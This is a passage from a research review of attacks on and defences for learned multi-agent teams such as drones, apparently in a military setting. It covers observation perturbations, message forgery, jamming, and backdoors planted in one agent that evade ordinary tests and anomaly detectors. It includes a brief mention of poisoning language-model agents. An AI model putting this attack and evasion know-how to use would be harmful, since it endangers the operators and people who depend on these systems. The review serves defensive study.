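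*Learning to Contest* (2026) measures how much training reduces exploitability in a group of six agents, one of which may try to take more than its share. An unprotected group scores 6 on its exploitability index, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for groups trained against one fixed, greedy strategy and 1.20 to 1.51 for groups trained in a league. But in some conditions, an agent that claimed everything took more than the trained exploiter did, so the league's scores understate how exploitable those groups are. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that population training in a two-player game generally made policies harder to exploit, but trained exploiters could still beat them.

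The computation required grows with the number of policies in the pool. Thirty policies on each side make 900 pairings, and every new policy needs its own training run. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible defence for KataGo but did not test it.

Population training protects only against weaknesses that the trained opponents find. If the opponent is a team, each best response is a learned team, which may settle on a poor plan, as agents do in the Climb Game. The defending team may then look hard to exploit only because its attackers coordinated badly. The pool of opponents also lacks any tactic that the simulator cannot represent.

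A team with several policies must switch between them together, or its members may follow different conventions. Ma and colleagues found that switching made almost no difference when the attacker had trained against every policy. When the attacker had trained against only a third of the policies, switching usually reduced the attacker's effectiveness, by 43% in one setting, but increased it by about 10% in another.

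### From games to combat

An enemy, like a hostile teammate, could not get this much practice against real vehicles, although cheap decoys would let it try more often. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs many encounters. An enemy would also see only part of what the team did. Differences in numbers or weapons might matter more than any flaw in a policy.

An enemy that captured a vehicle might practise against a copy of the vehicle's network. Ma and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may sell the same fixed policy to many customers and update it only after months or years. One successful attack would then threaten all those customers until the next update.

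Recordings could help an enemy adapt with fewer encounters. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that uses the history of earlier hands to exploit its current opponent. The agent made significant gains against flawed hand-written players, but combat lacks poker's fixed rules and many short, repeated hands. The enemy also does not need a machine to carry out a tactic, since Pelrine's games show that a person can learn one from a trained attacker and use it without the attacker's network.

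The Go results undermine one common reason for trusting a learned team, that it beats ordinary opponents. KataGo beat its ordinary opponents by a far wider margin than Comertler and colleagues' simulated fighters beat theirs. All of these attacks took place in games and simulators, so we don't know how many encounters an enemy would need to find a weakness in a physical team.

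## How can a team be attacked through its sensors, messages or training data?

An opponent can make a trained team fail just by moving in unusual ways. An adversary with some access to the team's equipment can also alter its agents' observations, their messages to one another or what they learn in training. In one simulation, altering one agent's observations cut a five-agent team's win rate from about 99% to zero. In another, a backdoor in one of eight agents did almost as much harm once an enemy triggered it. Each type of attack requires a different kind of access, and nearly all the evidence comes from simulations.

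### Small changes to observations

An observation attack adds a small change δ to what an agent observes, o. Attackers in these studies usually have a budget ε that limits the change, and they solve this problem:

maximize L(o + δ), subject to |δₖ| ≤ ε for every entry k

L measures how badly the agent acts. It might be high, for instance, when the agent's network gives a low probability to the action it would normally choose. The limit prevents any number in the observation from changing by more than ε.

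Such small changes can matter because they add up. Suppose a gate defender's network compares north with south by a weighted sum of 96 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker moves every input by 0.05 in the harmful direction, the comparison shifts by 96 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.48. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.05. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate the most harmful direction for each input. The usual method takes several small steps, recalculates the direction after each one and cuts back the change to any input that has moved beyond the budget.

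### Finding the mistake that hurts the team

An attack that makes an agent take the wrong action doesn't necessarily harm its team, since another action may work just as well. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the first study of observation attacks on cooperative teams. They attacked a QMIX team of five StarCraft units by altering the observations of one, a ranged unit called a Stalker. Under a standard gradient attack, the team still won 28.7% of its games. This did less damage than having the Stalker act at random, which left the team winning only 3.4%.

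The attacker also can't rely on QMIX's mixer to identify the most harmful action. The mixer learned from agents that chose their best actions, so its estimates are poor when one of them misbehaves. Lin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two steps:

1. Treat the other four agents as part of the environment, and train a policy by Q-learning to choose the Stalker's actions so that the team's reward is as low as possible. A penalty discourages actions that the Stalker's own network rates far below its best, because these are the hardest to provoke.
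2. At each moment of the game, search for a change to the Stalker's observation that makes its network choose the harmful action. The search alters two entries at a time and tries larger changes only if small ones fail.

The training in step 1 needs a simulator and the ability to run the team, but not the team's weights. The search in step 2 is white-box, so it does need the weights.

The attack cut the team's average reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from about 99% to zero. It was almost exactly as harmful as controlling the Stalker directly. The Stalker usually left its team at the start, hid until the others were nearly defeated, and then approached the enemy. Sometimes it also drew teammates away.

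Losing one fighter in five probably caused most of this harm, since random actions alone reduced the reward to 11.1. The changes were also not always small. Each of the observation's 96 entries ranged from −1 to 1, and the changes at each step added up to 8.3 on average, about as much as moving four entries from one end of their range to the other. A basic check for impossible readings might catch some of them.

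### Attackers who know less

An enemy will rarely have the weights of a fielded team. Andam and colleagues therefore studied how much harm an attacker can do without access to the weights, the agents' actions, their rewards or the training environment. The attacker knows the number of agents, the length of their observations and the range of valid values.

Their Misalign attack uses only observations. It exploits the fact that teammates in the same situation have related views, so an attacker can partly predict one agent's observation from the others'. The attacker records the team's observations, trains a network f to make these predictions and then looks for changes that make the predictions as wrong as possible:

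maximize the average over agents i of ‖f(o₋ᵢ + δ₋ᵢ) − (oᵢ + δᵢ)‖²

Here oᵢ is agent i's observation and o₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' observations. If two drones must intercept a moving target together, for example, the attack may make the target appear in a different place to each. Recordings of 1,000 steps were enough for a strong attack, and longer recordings didn't consistently make it stronger.

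Their other attack, called Hadamard, requires no recordings. The attacker can add changes to the agents' observations but can't read them. The attack shifts the observations in directions perpendicular to one another, changing more than half of the entries in each observation by the maximum amount allowed. If two drones observed a target's position on a map, the attack would shift the target north-east in one drone's observation and south-east in the other's. Shifting them in opposite directions would make the two observations differ more, but with three drones, the shifts can't all be opposite to one another.

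Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on ten tasks in which agents gather food on a grid, six tasks in a robot warehouse and six StarCraft battles. They compared the two with an imitation attack, in which the attacker trains a copy of the team from recordings of both observations and actions. In six of the ten food tasks, at least one of the new attacks matched or beat the imitation attack, despite using less information. In two StarCraft battles, Misalign came close to a white-box attack. Hadamard did well in the food and warehouse tasks, but in three of the StarCraft battles it was hardly better than random noise.

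These attackers know very little about the team but need a lot of access to it. In the main tests, they altered every agent's observations at every step. Misalign remained strong when it altered at least half of them. Andam and colleagues compare Misalign to intercepting data in transit, and Hadamard to feeding false signals to a GPS or lidar sensor. They leave open how an attacker would gain access to a whole team.

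An attack can also succeed by delaying a team without defeating it. In the food tasks, Misalign's effect on episode length ranged from a 6% decrease to a 34% increase at the smallest budget, 0.1. At the largest, 0.75, episodes were 12% to 286% longer. Delay would matter in drone defence, where defenders may have only seconds to act.

### Attacks planned over time

The attacks above mostly choose each change separately. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network that also uses short, medium and long stretches of the recent observations, actions and changes, so that each change can prepare for the next. In a football simulator, simpler attacks often made the player with the ball lose it, while the new attack tended to make the player pass to an opponent, which helped the other side score.

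Most of the tests used single agents. In the video game Breakout, the attack cut a PPO agent's score from 427 to 7 with access to the agent's weights, and to 20 without it. The best of the other attacks without the weights cut the score to 48. Once trained, the network took at most 2.6 milliseconds to produce a change, compared with 4 to 19 milliseconds for the other attacks, so computing time would not prevent its use against a moving vehicle.

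He and colleagues also attacked a QMIX team through one Stalker, on the same StarCraft map that Lin and colleagues used. Their attack lowered the team's reward and win rate more than did five attacks designed for single agents, and lowered its reward more than did one designed for teams. They report these results only in a chart, without exact numbers. The map is also a poor test of whether planning an attack over time helps, because Lin and colleagues' 2020 attack had already reduced the win rate to zero.

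### From simulated inputs to real sensors

In all these experiments, the attacker writes numbers directly into an agent's observation. In StarCraft, those numbers include an enemy's distance and health. A real vehicle has to work out such numbers from camera images, lidar and radar. *From Pixels to Policies* (Dán, 2025) describes the usual stages, in which software detects objects in each sensor's data, merges the results, tracks the objects, predicts their movements and then plans. An attacker outside the vehicle can only change what enters the first stage.

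Dán lists two physical attacks of this kind. One uses printed patches that mislead object-detection software, and the other uses "phantoms", projected or displayed images that the software detects as real objects. False satellite signals can also give small aircraft the wrong position. None of these methods lets an attacker freely choose every number that reaches the policy. For example, a patch that hides a vehicle from the camera may leave it visible to the lidar. The budget ε also has no clear physical meaning, because a tiny change to a policy's input may require a large change to the scene or may be impossible to produce.

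### How agents learn to communicate

Agents can use radio messages to make up for their limited views. The simplest method is for every agent to send its whole observation, but this uses a lot of bandwidth. Agents can instead learn what to send. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent chooses both an action and a message at every step. The message comes from a small fixed set and reaches the teammates before their next decision. Both choices are trained with Q-learning on the team's reward.

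The agents develop the meanings of their messages during training. Suppose the first gate defender can send only 0 or 1. If it happens to send 1 more often when it goes north, the second defender earns more reward by going south after receiving a 1. The first defender then earns more reward by sending 1 whenever it goes north. The meaning of 1 is a convention, like the choice of gates, and it exists only in the networks' weights.

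This training also teaches agents to rely on the messages they receive. In ordinary training, every message comes from a teammate that shares the same reward, so agents see no false messages and get no reward for doubting the ones they receive. An agent that ignored a useful message, or spent time checking it, would earn less. As a result, a false 1 sends the second defender south even if the first is already there.

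### Choosing the victim, the message and the moment

Standen and colleagues studied a white-box attacker who intercepts and alters messages sent to one agent but does not inject extra ones. The attacker tries to do as much harm as possible with few changes, since frequent changes are easier to detect.

The method calculates how strongly each incoming message affects the agent's choice of action. For each message, it adds up the sizes of the gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the message would matter. It then uses these totals for three decisions:

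- **Message:** alter the messages with the highest totals.
- **Victim:** attack the agent whose selected messages have the highest combined total.
- **Timing:** attack only when that combined total exceeds a threshold.

The attacker must also decide which mistake to provoke. Suppose an agent values going north at 10, waiting at 9.8 and going south at 2. A standard attack is designed only to stop it going north, so it may cause the agent to wait, which is almost as good. Standen and colleagues' "maximum loss" pushes the agent towards going south, the worst action, which is more harmful but harder to achieve. Their "weighted loss" weights each action in proportion to how bad it is, so in this case nearly all the weight falls on going south.

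Standen and colleagues tested their method in a navigation game, two predator games and two traffic games in which vehicles had to cross junctions without colliding. In each game, they attacked teams that shared whole observations and teams that used RIAL, at about 25%, 50% and 75% of steps, for a total of 30 scenarios. In the version of the study published at AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems, they report that their attacks did the most harm in half of the scenarios, and improved on the older attacks by 42% on average in those scenarios. Choosing messages by rank did at least as much harm as choosing them at random in 29 of the 30 scenarios.

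In the large traffic game, which had up to 20 vehicles, those that shared their observations averaged only 0.14 collisions per episode when there was no attack.

| Share of steps attacked | Collisions, best new attack | Collisions, best older attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.6 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 15.2 |
| 75% | 15.3 | 22.0 |

The new attacks did more harm than older ones when the attacker acted less often, but one older attack did more harm when the attacker acted most of the time. Another older attack changed the victim's action at every step it attacked, yet left the number of collisions at about 0.16. Counting changed actions is therefore a poor way to measure how vulnerable a team is.

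RIAL was much harder to attack. In the same traffic game, no attack caused more than 0.67 collisions per episode. One likely reason is that RIAL's messages are far apart. They are pairs of numbers such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which differ by 2, and the attacker could change a message by at most 1. Standen and colleagues point out that a receiver could replace any altered message with the nearest valid one. The attacker would then have to swap one valid message for another, which the experiments did not test.

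Some attacks improved the team's performance. In the navigation game, they raised the reward of teams that shared observations from 1.56 to as much as 2.04. This suggests that those teams had settled on a poor plan and the attack pushed them out of it. The attacker's calculations assume a well-trained team, so they may be less accurate against a badly trained one. The experiments did not include delayed messages, noisy channels or defended teams.

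### False messages and jamming

Jamming blocks messages by drowning out the radio signal. A false message, which gets through with the wrong content, can do more harm. Suppose the first defender picks a gate at random and reports it, and the second takes the other gate, so the team scores 1. If an enemy jams the radio and the second defender has to guess, the team covers both gates half the time and scores 0.5 on average. If the enemy reverses every report, both defenders always go to the same gate and the team scores 0.

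Jamming requires much less knowledge, because the enemy needs a strong enough transmitter on the right frequency but doesn't need to know what the messages mean or how the team will respond. It is also easier to notice, because a receiver can detect that expected messages have stopped. A team whose members act only on their own observations, as QMIX and MAPPO teams usually do, performs just as well when the radio fails, but a team that always had messages in training may do worse than guessing, since its networks were never trained on missing messages.

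Cryptography helps against false messages but not against jamming. A sender can attach a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and receivers can reject any message whose code doesn't match. This stops an outsider with only a radio from forging messages, but not an enemy who has captured a drone along with its keys. When drones relay messages for one another, as in the third CAGE challenge, a captured drone could also discard the messages it relays, or alter them if the codes protect only one hop at a time.

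### Poisoned training and backdoors

An adversary may act long before a mission by poisoning the training, which means altering the observations, actions, rewards or simulator from which the agents learn. Some poisoning simply makes the team worse, and ordinary tests would probably reveal that. A backdoor is harder to find because the policy has to meet two goals:

- without the trigger, π(o) ≈ π_clean(o), so the policy acts almost like a clean one
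- with the trigger, π(õ) → a*, so the policy takes the action the attacker wants

Here õ is the observation containing the trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes MARNet, an early backdoor attack on cooperative teams that combined a trigger with altered actions and rewards during training. It also describes One4All, a later attack that poisons a team through the observations or rewards of a single agent.

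*BLAST* also uses one agent, and its trigger is a pattern of movement. Over four or five steps, an enemy unit near the backdoored agent makes a set series of moves at certain distances from it, for example west and then east. No single observation contains the whole trigger, but the agent can recognize it because its recurrent network keeps information from earlier steps.

The attacker takes a trained team and retrains one agent while keeping the others frozen. A trigger appears in 2% to 5% of the training episodes, and for the next 20 or 40 steps the attacker replaces the agent's normal reward with two others. The first rises as the teammates' observations get closer to the worst situation in earlier recordings. The second rises when the agent's action changes what its teammates do next. The attacker calculates this second reward by running each step twice in the simulator, once with the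 agent's normal action and once with the new one.

The table gives the win rates of teams on three StarCraft maps, where each team had one backdoored agent.

| Team and training | Clean team | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines, QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3 Marines, MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 5 mixed units, QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 mixed units, MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |
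| 8 Marines, QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8 Marines, MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |

An earlier version of the attack gave similar results. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) reports that it had a 91.6% success rate against teams trained with VDN and QMIX and changed their normal performance by 3.7%.

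As with other hostile teammates, the win rate may have fallen partly because the team lost a fighter, especially in a team of three. A pursuit game gives better evidence that the backdoored agent misleads its teammates. In an example episode with eight pursuers, all seven clean agents earned less while the backdoor was active. Most did not recover quickly afterwards, because the backdoored agent had drawn some of them into bad positions.

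The trigger may be hard to use outside a game. It requires an enemy unit to keep its distance from one particular agent within narrow ranges. In StarCraft, the agent receives those distances exactly, but a drone would have to estimate them with noisy sensors, and wind could disrupt the pattern.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A normal performance test can miss a backdoor because the team performs almost normally until the trigger appears. In the table, the backdoor lowered the ordinary win rate by three to seven percentage points. A buyer who has no clean version of the same team for comparison can't tell whether a backdoor or a slightly worse training run caused such a loss.

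Testers are also unlikely to produce the trigger by accident. If it appears by chance in one episode in a million, 10,000 test episodes would have only about a 1% chance of including it. Even if it did appear, testers would see a single unexplained defeat, which they could mistake for an ordinary loss. Reading the software's code wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because it exists only in the network's weights.

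Some methods look for poisoned samples by checking for unusual activity inside a network. The BLAST paper tested two of them on 28,000 normal and 950 poisoned samples from a VDN team, and neither could separate the two groups. Both methods were designed for networks that classify data, not for agents that act over time.

If every member of a team is supposed to run the same network, a simpler check is to compare the files, which will reveal a single altered copy. To evade this check, the attacker would have to poison the shared network itself, which would put the backdoor in every vehicle.

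### Where an adversary can get into the training

Few armed forces or companies will build every part of a learned team themselves. *BLAST* considers two ways in: the attacker supplies one member of a mixed team, or runs a platform to which the owner has outsourced the training. Other research adds several more:

- **Finished networks.** An attacker may not need to touch the training at all. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes InfrectroRL, an attack that edits the weights of an already trained network without any data. It also describes TrojanentRL, which tampers with the stored experience on which training draws.
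- **Recorded demonstrations.** Some policies learn by copying examples instead of collecting rewards. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, planted backdoors in such policies through small edits to the dataset. They could then attack with only black-box access to the trained policy.
- **Combined updates.** Vehicles from several owners may each train a local copy of a model and send their updates to a central server, which combines them. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that backdoors are hard to detect at that stage, because the combined model still does well on its other tasks.
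- **Exchanged policies.** In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), several attackers each hide part of a backdoor in the policies they share. An honest agent that learns from all of them puts the parts together, although no single policy contains the whole.
- **The place where data is collected.** *Malice in Agentland* (2025) covers agents built on language models, which an attacker can poison by changing the environment in which they gather experience, without access to the training itself. Learned teams could face a similar risk if their developers retrain them on data from the field, where the enemy controls part of what the sensors record.

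Retraining a team every few weeks makes these attack routes more important, because each update gives an adversary another chance to interfere.

### A backdoor on a physical robot

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested backdoors on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and lidar. It had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, meant to make the robot turn, stop or drive straight towards an obstacle. The researchers trained the policy in a simulator, with the trigger in 5% of the training steps, then ran it on the real robot.

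A robot without the backdoor reached its goal in 91.1% of trials. The backdoored robot reached it in 89.1% of trials without the trigger patch and obeyed the trigger in 83.5% of trials with it. Under three older attacks, all developed mainly in simulation, the robot obeyed the trigger in only 21.3% to 57.0% of trials.

The difference arises because the patch changes the camera image but not the lidar readings, which vary with the robot's position. A policy that has learned one fixed combination of the two may fail to respond to another. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the robot on versions of the patch that varied in size, angle and lighting. When they used a single fixed patch instead, the attack's success rate fell to 43.4%. Poisoning more of the training helped only a little. With 15% poisoned, the trigger worked in 89.4% of trials, but normal performance fell to 81.6%, which a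 careful tester might notice.

This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive the move from a simulator to a real machine. But the experiment used one robot in a room with fixed obstacles, so it does not show that a backdoored vehicle could mislead physical teammates. The attack also required more than a few altered images, because it adds a separate training step that pushes the policy towards the harmful action. An attacker who could only slip data into an honest developer's collection might be much less successful.

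### What each attacker must hold

The next table compares the routes, with jamming separate from false messages.

| Route | What the attacker must hold | Harm shown in simulated teams | Shown on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A way to change one or more members' inputs during the mission, and the weights for the most precise attacks | One altered agent in five cut wins from about 99% to zero (Lin and colleagues) | Patches and phantoms against the perception of single vehicles (Dán), but not these attacks on teams |
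| False messages | Control of messages in transit or of a member with valid keys, and in the strongest tests the weights | Collisions rose from 0.14 to 22 per episode (Standen and colleagues) | Not in these experiments |
| Jamming | A transmitter within range | Not measured in these experiments | Possible with ordinary radios, but these experiments did not measure its effect on learned teams |
| Training | Access to the data, simulator, training code or finished network, and later a way to produce the trigger | One backdoored agent in eight cut wins from 96.8% to 4.6% (*BLAST*) | One wheeled robot, with 83.5% success (Huang and colleagues) |

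An attacker who uses sensors or messages has to be near the team, or already inside its communications network, on every mission. Capturing a vehicle gives the attacker most of that access and may also provide the weights and keys. A backdoor requires access only once, perhaps years earlier and in another country, and it then reaches the whole fleet if the vehicles share a policy network. Its weakness is that the attacker must still trigger it by producing the right pattern in front of the right vehicle at the moment it would do the most harm.

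## Can a team be trained to withstand attack?

Developers can make a learned team much harder to defeat by attacking it during training. On one StarCraft map, this raised a team's win rate under a severe attack from 7% to 88%. But the protection is strongest against attacks like those used in training, and a team that withstands one kind of attack can fail badly under another. Some methods come with mathematical guarantees, but these hold only within narrow limits.

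### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the joint policy π with the highest expected reward J. Adversarial training adds an attacker u, from a set U of attackers that the developer considers possible, and looks for the policy whose worst result is best:

max over π of [ min over u in U of J(π, u) ]

In practice, developers run attacks during training so that the team learns to cope with them. League training applies a similar idea to opponents outside the team. In a large task, developers can only approximate the inner minimum, which is the team's return against the worst attacker, just as they can only approximate exploitability. A team may therefore look more robust than it is.

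In the two-gate game, a policy that is robust to attack can score lower when there is no attack. Suppose an adversary may control either defender, and both still choose their gates at the same time. A team that follows its convention scores 1 without an attack and 0 with one. If both defenders choose at random, they cover both gates half the time, and a hostile defender cannot lower that score because it cannot predict the other's choice. This is the max-min policy, and it averages 0.5 with or without an attack. If the chance of attack is p, the convention averages 1 − p, so the max-min policy is better only when p is greater than 0.5.

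The answer also depends on what U contains. If the hostile defender can see where the other defender is heading before choosing a gate, it can always go to the same one, and no policy scores above 0.

### Striking the helpers

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* assumes an attacker who can override agents' actions for a limited number of steps and knows both the full state and the team's own value estimates. Each attack has three stages:

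1. Choose one agent at random and force it to take the action with the lowest team value Q.
2. Calculate how a single learning step would change the other agents' values in response. The agents whose preferences would change most are the likely helpers.
3. Override the helpers' actions for the next few steps, again choosing the actions with the lowest team value.

The attacker also chooses when to strike. It uses a prediction network to forecast the coming states, then estimates how much team value it could destroy by starting at each of the next 20 steps. It is more likely to strike when the expected loss is large. The matching defence, WALL, trains the team under these attacks so that it does not rely on the same few helpers.

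This attacker depends on the team's value estimates, which for QMIX can be arbitrary outside the team's convention. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks based on such values often made units move back and forth to little purpose. It introduces an attack that targets the links between agents instead.

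At the start of each episode, the attacker randomly splits the team into two groups. It chooses its attacks using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. It sets to zero the entries in each agent's observation that reveal most about the other group's actions, so the groups can no longer observe each other. With some probability, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with those least related to what the other group is doing. In StarCraft, this usually made the smaller group retreat. During training, the attacks become more frequent as the team learns to win despite them.

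Lee and colleagues compared nine training methods on six StarCraft maps. The table gives win rates for four of them on the map with eight Marines on each side. The one-step attack uses the gradient of one agent's network to calculate a small harmful change to that agent's observation.

| Training | No attack | One-step observation attack | Wolfpack attack | Interaction-breaking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
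| Ordinary QMIX | 92.8% | 75.7% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Against the one-step attack | 98.0% | 96.5% | 41.7% | 10.4% |
| Against Wolfpack (WALL) | 96.5% | 92.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% |
| Against interaction-breaking | 99.3% | 95.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% |

WALL worked well against Wolfpack, the attack it was trained on, but hardly helped against the new interaction-breaking attack. The same was true on the other maps. Under the new attack, none of the eight older methods won more than 39.2% of games on any map, while the new method won between 78.3% and 91.7%. The new method also did fairly well against Wolfpack, which was not part of its training, and outperformed WALL against that attack on two of the six maps. Unlike in the two-gate game, the added robustness did not reduce performance in normal battles, probably because these maps leave the team some room for error.

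The teams also learned some useful habits. When one Marine was in danger, a healthier one moved forward to hold the line. On a map with a medical unit, wounded units went to find the medical unit after the attacker had driven it away. In a battle of three Marines against three, the new method won 25% of games with one Marine missing, while no other method won more than about 3%. That is still low, and on four of the six maps no method could cope with two missing units.

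The comparison slightly favours the new method, because Lee and colleagues tuned its extra settings for each map but kept the standard settings for the shared parts of training. One of the extra settings limits the size of the group that the attacker may disrupt. If this limit is too high, the attack is so severe that the team cannot learn.

### When nobody knows who is hostile

Both of those defences prepare a team for disruption in general. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead train agents to work out which teammate is hostile. At the start of each episode, each agent randomly receives a type θᵢ, 0 for loyal or 1 for hostile. At most one agent is hostile, it stays hostile for the whole episode, and it may take any action. The others do not know the types, but each updates its belief about them by Bayes'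 rule as its history H grows.

Suppose the second gate defender starts with a 10% belief that the first is hostile. A loyal partner breaks the convention in 5% of rounds, by accident, and a hostile one does so in 80%. After one break, the belief rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

and after a second break in a row it rises to 97%.

Earlier robust methods chose a policy for the average case under the starting belief p(θ). The new method uses the current belief p(θ | H):

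max over π of the average, under p(θ | H), of [ min over hostile policies of V_θ ]

V_θ is the team's expected future reward when the types are θ. To calculate the benefit over ten rounds of the two-gate game, suppose the second defender follows the convention until the first breaks it, then chooses at random. With a loyal partner that never errs, the team scores 10. With a partner that turns hostile at once, it scores 0 in the first round and an average total of 4.5 over the other nine. A team that always chooses at random averages 5 in both cases, which is half a point more with a hostile partner but five points less with a loyal one.

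As time goes to infinity, the belief-based policy provably scores at least as well as the older kind against the worst attacker. The proof relies on the agents' beliefs converging to the truth. But missions are short, and a hostile agent that acts loyally until a decisive moment reveals nothing before then. The ten rounds above count equally, but if the last were worth more than the other nine combined, a hostile partner would do best to act loyally until then.

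Li, Guo and colleagues report that the method clearly beat earlier defences in a small matrix game, a food-gathering task and StarCraft. The tests included hostile agents trained against the finished team, the kind of attacker that AMI produces.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* studies a harder case in which the team has no starting belief and has to learn while under attack. A central controller announces a plan for every agent. An unknown, fixed group of hostile agents sees the plan and may secretly replace its part. The controller sees the reward and the next state but never the actions the agents took.

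The goal is security, which the researchers define by the worst case. W(π) is the expected reward of policy π against the most harmful replacements, and v* is the highest W that any policy can reach. Over K episodes, the total shortfall splits into two parts:

Σ (v* − W(πₖ)) = Σ (v* − mₖ) + Σ (mₖ − W(πₖ))

Here mₖ is the expected reward against what the hostile agents actually did in episode k. The controller can learn to reduce the first part. It cannot observe the second part, the "response gap", which measures how far the hostile agents held back.

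Suppose the team can follow plan A or plan B, and a hostile agent has an action that would ruin one of them. If the agent never uses that action during the trials, both plans succeed every time, and the team cannot learn which one is safe. The researchers prove that in such cases every learning method has an expected shortfall of at least K/2 in one of two situations that it cannot tell apart. Good results against a hostile agent are therefore weak evidence of security unless that agent was trying to do as much damage as it could.

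The paper's own learning method limits the expected total shortfall over K episodes to roughly H²S√(AK) plus the response gap, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The first term grows more slowly than K, so its average per episode shrinks as K increases. But √A is 3,125 for ten drones with five manoeuvres each, and the method needs a planning step that nobody has shown to be computable in reasonable time. It also relies on a central controller, which a team that has lost its radio links would not have.

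### False positions among small aircraft

An attack on satellite positioning is more physically specific than the general attacks above. Small drones that share airspace broadcast their own GPS positions, so when GPS is wrong, a drone may have the wrong position for itself and for every neighbour at once. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, trained delivery drones to keep their distance from one another in these conditions. The drones all run the same policy, which can only raise or lower speed by 5 knots or hold it steady.

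At each step, with probability R, the attacker replaces the true traffic picture S with a false one, Ξ. No entry may change by more than its limit in κ, which is 60 metres for each position coordinate. Training an attacker to find the worst Ξ would be slow, so the researchers derive a formula. Over small distances, the critic's value V is nearly a straight-line function of each entry, so the attacker lowers V most by moving every entry as far as possible in the direction that reduces it:

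Ξ = S − κ · sign(∇V(S))

V then falls by about the sum, over all entries, of each entry's limit κ times the size of V's slope in that entry. For example, if both limits are 60 metres, and V rises by 0.01 per metre of x and falls by 0.005 per metre of y, the attacker shifts x by −60 metres and y by +60 metres, and V falls by about 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The error of this estimate is at most (L/2)‖κ‖², where L measures how quickly the slope can change, so halving all the limits cuts the maximum error to a quarter.

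The researchers first train an ordinary policy on accurate data. They then freeze this policy and its critic, use the frozen critic to calculate the attacks, and train a second policy with R at values from 0 to 0.5. One penalty discourages the new policy from acting differently on true and false data about the same traffic. Another keeps it close to the original policy when the data are accurate. Without the second penalty, the drones had many near-collisions even when nobody was attacking.

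Zongo and colleagues tested both policies over 100 simulated episodes at each level of corruption, on two routes of about 10 km that cross and later merge. They counted a near-collision when two drones came within 100 metres of each other. The ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions until about 25% of observations were false, and the robust policy had almost none until about 35%. At 95%, the ordinary policy had about 18 per episode and the robust one about 5.

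This is a real improvement, but the simulated attack is probably milder than actual spoofing. It corrupts each step independently, so accurate readings still arrive between the false ones. A spoofer who has captured a drone's GPS receiver could falsify every reading and gradually move the position by more than 60 metres. The result at 95% is closer to that situation than the result at 35% is.

The formula also chooses the false traffic data that the critic scores worst, which is not necessarily the data that would make the drone act most dangerously. A spoofer who wants a collision might prefer to make two converging drones appear safely apart. With errors of 60 metres in both coordinates for both drones, their apparent distance could be wrong by as much as 170 metres.

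The researchers also prove that the average loss from false pictures is at most

(γR / (1 − γ)) · M · √(2B)

where M is the largest possible size of an action's value and B measures how differently the policy acts on true and false pictures. This is reassuring only if B is tiny. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.35, for instance, B has to be below about 0.0017 before the limit drops under 2M, the largest loss that is possible at all.

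### Guarantees for small changes

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. Randomized smoothing is the best-known example for observations. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds random noise of size σ to each, and takes the action that its network chooses most often. If that action wins in a share p of the copies, no change with a total size below the radius r can alter the choice:

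r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Total size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1, an action chosen for 90% of the copies has a radius of 0.128, and one chosen for 99% has a radius of 0.233. If it is chosen for only half, the radius is zero.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) applied this idea to four simulated robots that cross an 8×8 grid to reach their goals. All four share one network, and each observes only the 5×5 area around it. Ahmed compared ordinary PPO with training on attacked observations, then added a small reward for a large certified radius. The table gives the share of robots that reached their goals.

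| Training | No attack | Worst of 21 attack settings | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Attacked observations | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Attacked observations, then radius term | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Radius term on another policy's recorded trips | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The policy in the last row had the largest certified radius but performed worst under attack, which is a reason not to choose a policy by its certificate. It had learned from recorded trips of a better policy, and when it acted on its own it reached situations that the recordings did not cover.

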